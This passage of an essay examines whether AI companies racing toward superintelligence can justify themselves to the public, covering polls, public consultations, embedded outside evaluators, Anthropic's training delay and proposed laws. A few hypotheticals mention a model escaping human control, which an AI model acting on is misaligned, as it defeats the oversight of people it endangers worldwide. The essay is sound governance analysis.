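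But every company can reason this way, and several have. Häggström describes how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of all humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company hoped to be the safe one, and together they created the race that each now cites as its reason to continue. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" manufacturers exist. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a rival's superintelligence could kill Anthropic's customers, while a rival's truck wouldn't burn Ford's. But he is right that the excuse would let every company carry on indefinitely.

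A company that defends its work by pointing to its rivals is already offering the public a justification, so it can't also claim to owe none. It should give people the means to check what it says. They would want to know why the company thinks it is safer than its rivals, whether it is speeding them up, and whether it supports a binding agreement that would slow everyone down. Amodei has gone some way towards this by calling for coordination between companies and governments.

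No vision of the future could satisfy everyone. Some people want to live to 150, and others think a life without hard work would be empty. If a justification had to win everyone's agreement, no company or government could give one. But reasonable people can accept a decision without sharing the vision behind it. Two people who trade apples for bananas have different reasons for the same exchange, and some philosophers think a law can likewise be justified to different people for different reasons. A patient might support medical AI for its cures, and a taxpayer might support it because it makes hospitals cheaper.

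People can also accept a fair way of deciding even when they dislike the result, as voters do when their party loses. But this argument is weaker for decisions that are hard to undo, which need a stronger justification. The losing side can usually try again at the next election, but nobody could vote to reverse an extinction or, perhaps, the release of an AI that had escaped human control.

### Three test cases

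A company could find in tests that its next model has a 5% chance of escaping human control, hide the results, advertise the model as safe and win the approval of 80% of the public. It would have descriptive legitimacy, but the public would be responding to a claim the company knows is false. *Noumenal Power* (Forst, 2015) emphasises that bad justifications can move people as effectively as good ones, so people's acceptance of a justification doesn't show that they should accept it. Williams would also discount the approval, because the company produced it. The company would have failed in its duty, and no poll would reveal this until the test results leaked.

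A second company wants to build a model that designs vaccines. It publishes its test results, lets hostile experts examine the model, answers their criticisms in plain language and gets a licence from an elected government. Only 30% of the public approve, perhaps because people dislike the company's founder. On Rawls's view, the company's justification can be sound even though most people reject it, as long as they have good reason to accept it. Philosophers who put more weight on participation would add that the public must have had a real chance to say no, which the licensing requirement gives them.

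But nearly every company believes it is in this position, and a company is a poor judge of its own reasons. The hostile experts and the licence matter because without them, the company would have only its own word that its critics were mistaken.

The third company has the approval of most Americans and a licence from Congress, but its model could kill people everywhere. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and more than 76 million of those would be outside the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Congress doesn't represent those people, and they can't vote its members out.

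Philosophers disagree about what an AI company owes people in other countries. Rawls developed his account of legitimacy for the citizens of a single country. Forst thinks the right to justification applies wherever some people have power over others, and under Scanlon's test a woman in Nairobi could object just as a woman in Ohio could. Forst and Scanlon are more convincing when the risk is death, because living in another country doesn't make the woman in Nairobi any safer. The company could argue that foreigners may also share in the cures AI produces, but it still has to give them that reason. Häggström thinks American regulation should lead quickly to binding international agreements.

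### What polls can and cannot show

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* argues that if AI leaders took democracy seriously, they would immediately shut down all research aimed at making AI more capable, because the public doesn't like AI. This summary of the polls omits the popularity of medical cures, and the argument treats public disapproval as settling what companies may do. A poll that finds distrust of AI leaders is good evidence that they lack descriptive legitimacy, but people can disapprove of something that has a sound justification, as they might with a vaccine company.

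Companies can't dismiss the polls either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes descriptive legitimacy, which is whether people believe an authority is legitimate, from making AI systems behave as intended. An AI company could fully succeed at the second and still have people reject its authority. Max Weber thought that a social order is more stable when people believe it is legitimate than when they obey only from habit or self-interest, so a company that people don't consider legitimate will find it harder to keep its power.

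Polls about what people value can also help a company see what a justification would have to address. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when people could justify it in terms of their own beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. Most Americans want humans to stay in control and want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence. A company that ignored both wishes would struggle to justify itself in terms of the public's beliefs. But polls can't show whether a company's evidence of safety is any good.

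Becoming popular would not remove a company's duty to justify itself. If most Americans trusted AI leaders instead of distrusting them, Hubinger's estimate of the risk would be the same, and just as many people would never have agreed to take that risk.

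## What would count as a justification, and what has been offered so far?

A company that accepts a duty to justify itself still has to decide what to offer the public. The arguments for that duty suggest four tests:

1. Does the offer give people reasons that they can challenge?
2. Can outsiders check the facts behind those reasons?
3. Can the people affected change the decision?
4. Does the offer bind the company when keeping to it is expensive?

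Suppose a factory wants to burn waste near a town. It would pass all four tests if it published its case, let the town's own chemist measure the smoke, accepted the council's power to refuse a licence, and shut the furnace whenever the smoke exceeded the limit, even in its most profitable month. Handing out a promotional leaflet would not meet any of these tests.

A justification can combine several measures, such as an essay that gives reasons and an inspection that checks the facts. AI companies have given many reasons and have begun to let outsiders check some facts, but they have not let the public change any major decision about what they build.

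### Essays, advertisements and surveys

The strongest part of AI leaders' essays is the reasons they give. In his November essay, Amodei explains why he thinks a cautious company should be among those building the most capable models. He says that when Anthropic adopts a good safety practice, the practice attracts recruits who care about it. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

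Readers can argue with this reasoning but can't easily check it, because much of the evidence consists of private conversations between recruits and rival companies. Advertisements offer less justification. OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement, in February 2025, moved from the discovery of fire to the Moon landing and then to ChatGPT. It implied that AI is one of humanity's great advances but made no claim a viewer could test.

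A company that surveys the public still decides what to do about the results. In the Anthropic Public Record, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 68% of Republicans. Anthropic links the results to its policy proposals, including compulsory independent testing and government power to block or recall dangerous AI. But it had announced those proposals before it published the survey, and its summary of them doesn't mention legal liability for harm, the measure respondents chose most often. The survey would have had more influence if Anthropic had said beforehand which results would change its position.

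### Consultations about chatbots

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried more ambitious ways of consulting the public. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. One team had Americans discuss how chatbots should answer questions about medicine, vaccines and wars, and used GPT-4 to turn their views into draft rules. The final rules had at least 70% support in every group the team examined, including supporters of both main parties. The team said the process could handle more than 1,500 people in two weeks for around $10,000, so cost is a poor reason not to consult the public.

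OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for now. In January 2024, it announced a team to build public input into its models. In August 2025, it compared its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour with the views of about 1,000 people, then changed some of the rules they disagreed with and kept others.

Anthropic ran its experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a *constitution*, a set of principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and voted on one another's suggestions. About half of their list overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than the other and did equally well at language and mathematics.

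Anthropic added only one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. In January 2026 it replaced that list of principles with a long document written by its staff with advice from outside experts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found no other attempt to involve the public in this kind of training, and noted that the 2023 exercise included only US citizens.

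Consultation is also harder than it looks. In an analysis of what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked which principles an AI should follow, truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of them requested. It was requested by 49%, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some even unpopular views. People who merge such answers into one list of principles therefore make many of the decisions themselves. The answers averaged only 40 words, so respondents might have agreed more, or less, after discussing them.

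Later consultations have covered more subjects. In late 2025, the Stanford lab that had run Meta's forum on chatbots organized another on AI agents, with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. The Collective Intelligence Project's 2026 dialogue asked about work and wealth, but the project had no power to act on the answers. None of these consultations let the public decide whether a company should build superintelligence.

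Ireland's Citizens' Assembly is an example of a stronger link. Parliament set it up in 2016 with 99 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended allowing abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters approved the change.

### Can consultation be a cover?

Critics say a company can consult people to make a settled plan look publicly approved. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, made a similar complaint in 1969. She described a ladder of participation with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle and called it tokenism when officials listened to residents but kept all the power. In 2020, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in machine learning, where companies use people's contributions to appear fair.

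Even elected governments sometimes disregard the public input they ask for. In 2019, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without a filter", but he rejected some and weakened others. At their last meeting, the convention's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

The companies say they are still learning how to consult people, and that asking is better than guessing. OpenAI called its 2023 projects experiments. Anthropic says that measuring the public's hopes and concerns more clearly will help companies meet them. Companies can also fairly say that 1,000 volunteers have no right to decide for a whole country, and that legislatures should make the binding decisions.

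This was a good answer in 2023, when nobody knew whether the methods would work. It is weaker now, because the early projects produced usable rules and the companies still haven't given the public authority over even a narrow question. They could do so without handing over the whole business. Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, can overrule the company on whether a particular post stays up. But its advice on general policy doesn't bind Meta. In January 2025, Meta announced changes that included ending its American fact-checking programme, and the board later criticized their haste.

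A simple way to detect token consultation is to ask the company what it would have done differently if the public had given a different answer. If it can't name anything, the exercise was research or publicity.

### Outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic began letting outsiders check much more of what it does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help criminals or competitors if published. A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, therefore sees the information and publishes its conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

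Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows how much redactions can matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact anything non-public, which is much broader than the categories it had announced in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

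Even so, the public learned something important that only someone who had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report could have told them. The public version described the speedup as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. It put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In a separate review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

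OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could make a warning about a model much less useful if the model is released in the meantime.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank.

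Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic, but within two months of his writing this in September, METR had published a finding that Anthropic's own public report had obscured. Publishing such findings is useful if someone else can act on them. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic, says that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

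### The training delay

Slowing down can show whether a company will accept a competitive disadvantage for safety. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and make it behave more reliably. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to projects including safety research. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

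The six-week delay may postpone danger by much less than six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. If Anthropic's staff find a better training method in December, they can use it in January and train a better model than the one they would have started in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay could still improve safety if Anthropic uses the time to protect the model from theft.

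Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The table shows estimates of how much these waits would delay later milestones, from Lifland and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait | Source |
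| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

The delays can exceed a single wait because a company would wait again after each new model. They are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement doesn't make them more reliable. Both also assume that the company keeps waiting after each new model throughout the period, which a voluntary experiment doesn't guarantee.

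Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, even the legal wait he proposes would add only about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

It is hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up. It lost time and moved staff, but *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little or thought a reputation for caution would attract customers, or the shares may have risen for unrelated reasons. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had doubted that Anthropic's earlier call for a global slowdown was genuine,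 telling Scientific American that Amodei seemed to want to go "full speed ahead". The delay is some evidence against his view, though not much if it delays dangerous AI by only a few days.

A company can also reverse a voluntary delay whenever it likes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions. OpenAI's pause that summer was a one-off decision. Altman said a security breach had forced the company to stop training its models, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down. A company in that position has a reason to want a rule that binds its rivals too.

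### A share of the wealth

OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would automatically give Americans a stake in AI companies. The fund addresses the common fear that others will receive the gains, but the payments depend on how much it owns. If it held 5% of companies worth $10 trillion, its $500 billion stake would come to about $1,470 for each of 340 million Americans, and a 4% return would pay each about $59 a year. Paying everyone $1,000 a month at the same return would take a fund of about $102 trillion. The fund could replace wages only if AI made these companies vastly more valuable or the public owned far more of them.

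A dividend is also secure only if the law protects it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

People seem to want both a payment and a say in how such a fund works. The Collective Intelligence Project asked participants in its 2026 dialogue who should run a global fund. For a new fund, 52% preferred a small team of experts, but once it operated worldwide, 69% preferred a large representative council. When asked how members should be chosen, 48% favored expertise, 34% election and 11% government appointment.

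OpenAI can't create a national fund by itself. Until Congress passes a law, the proposal costs the company little. People in other countries would bear the same risks as Americans but receive no payment.

The table applies the four tests to what companies have offered so far.

| Offer | Reasons to challenge | Facts to check | Public can change the decision | Binding when costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
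| Essays | Yes | Few | No | No |
| Surveys | Few | Results only | No | No |
| Consultations | Some | Some | Only details of chatbot behaviour, if the company agrees | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Some | Many, subject to redaction | No | Company can end access |
| Delay and waiting period | Yes | Some, through evaluators | No | Company can reverse them |
| Public wealth fund | Yes | Not until it exists | Through Congress | Only if it becomes law |

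Companies could improve most of these results by themselves, for instance by redacting less. But public control over the whole industry requires law, because a company that submitted to a public vote would bind only itself.

### Which laws do people want?

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI, and slow the development of the most capable models. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, through a defined procedure. Amodei opposes a complete pause, which he considers unworkable and undesirable. Lifland supports the testing and the government's power to block models, but wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

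In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested what kind of rules the public prefers. In December 2025, they ran a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Their choices show how much each feature matters to them, even if they couldn't put a number on it, just as someone's repeated choices between flats show how much she cares about size, rent and location.

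The 14,239 respondents came from online panels in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either innovation or people's safety. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

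A proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as large. These figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim or the same rule-maker. Without those pairs, people chose safety over innovation by roughly 61% to 39%, but government over firms by only about 53% to 47%. The table shows how preferences differed between countries.

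| Country | Aim | Who writes the rules | Where they apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Britain | Safety | Government | Internationally |
| Germany | Safety | Government | Internationally |
| China | No clear preference | Government | Nationally |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | Internationally |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | Internationally |
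| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | Internationally |

The least popular package combined innovation, rules written by firms, and national control. Lundgren and Tallberg say this package resembles the current American approach. Americans, however, preferred safety and government rules.

The preference for safety is the most reliable result. It was similar for workplaces, policing and war, and slightly stronger among the 61% of respondents who passed an attention check. But "people's safety" is an attractive phrase, and respondents chose without being told how much innovation people would lose. The preference for government is much less reliable. It was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, so it must have been close to zero at the start.

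### Rules from a government people distrust

The public's low opinion of government makes a legal solution harder. In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted the federal government barely more than AI companies to make decisions about AI. A law that transfers a decision from Amodei to a federal official may therefore still leave it with someone the public distrusts.

Distrust of government doesn't seem to make people want less regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that it had no significant effect on whether people thought AI needed regulating. But the more people trusted their government, the more strongly they preferred that it, rather than firms, write the rules. Even people who trusted technology companies had a slight preference for the government.

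The experiment offered only those two rule-makers, and many people might have preferred a third. Anthropic's respondents trusted independent experts far more than any government body. But these experts can't impose fines or be voted out. A law could have legislators decide how much risk is acceptable and set the penalties, while an agency with its own technical staff inspects companies and publishes the reasons for its decisions. Courts would hear appeals, and a separate body would investigate accidents. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes but doesn't regulate airlines, so it is free to blame the aviation regulator.

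Dividing power this way also protects companies. A president who could block any model on his own might use that power to punish a critic, and the Department of War has already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its AI. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees the government should have the power, but he expects disputes about judgment calls to continue because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well.

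National laws would still leave most of the world without a say. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two governments would probably have to agree to slow down together. They can expect little pressure at home to do so, since China and the United States were the only two of the seven countries in the experiment where the public showed no preference for international rules.
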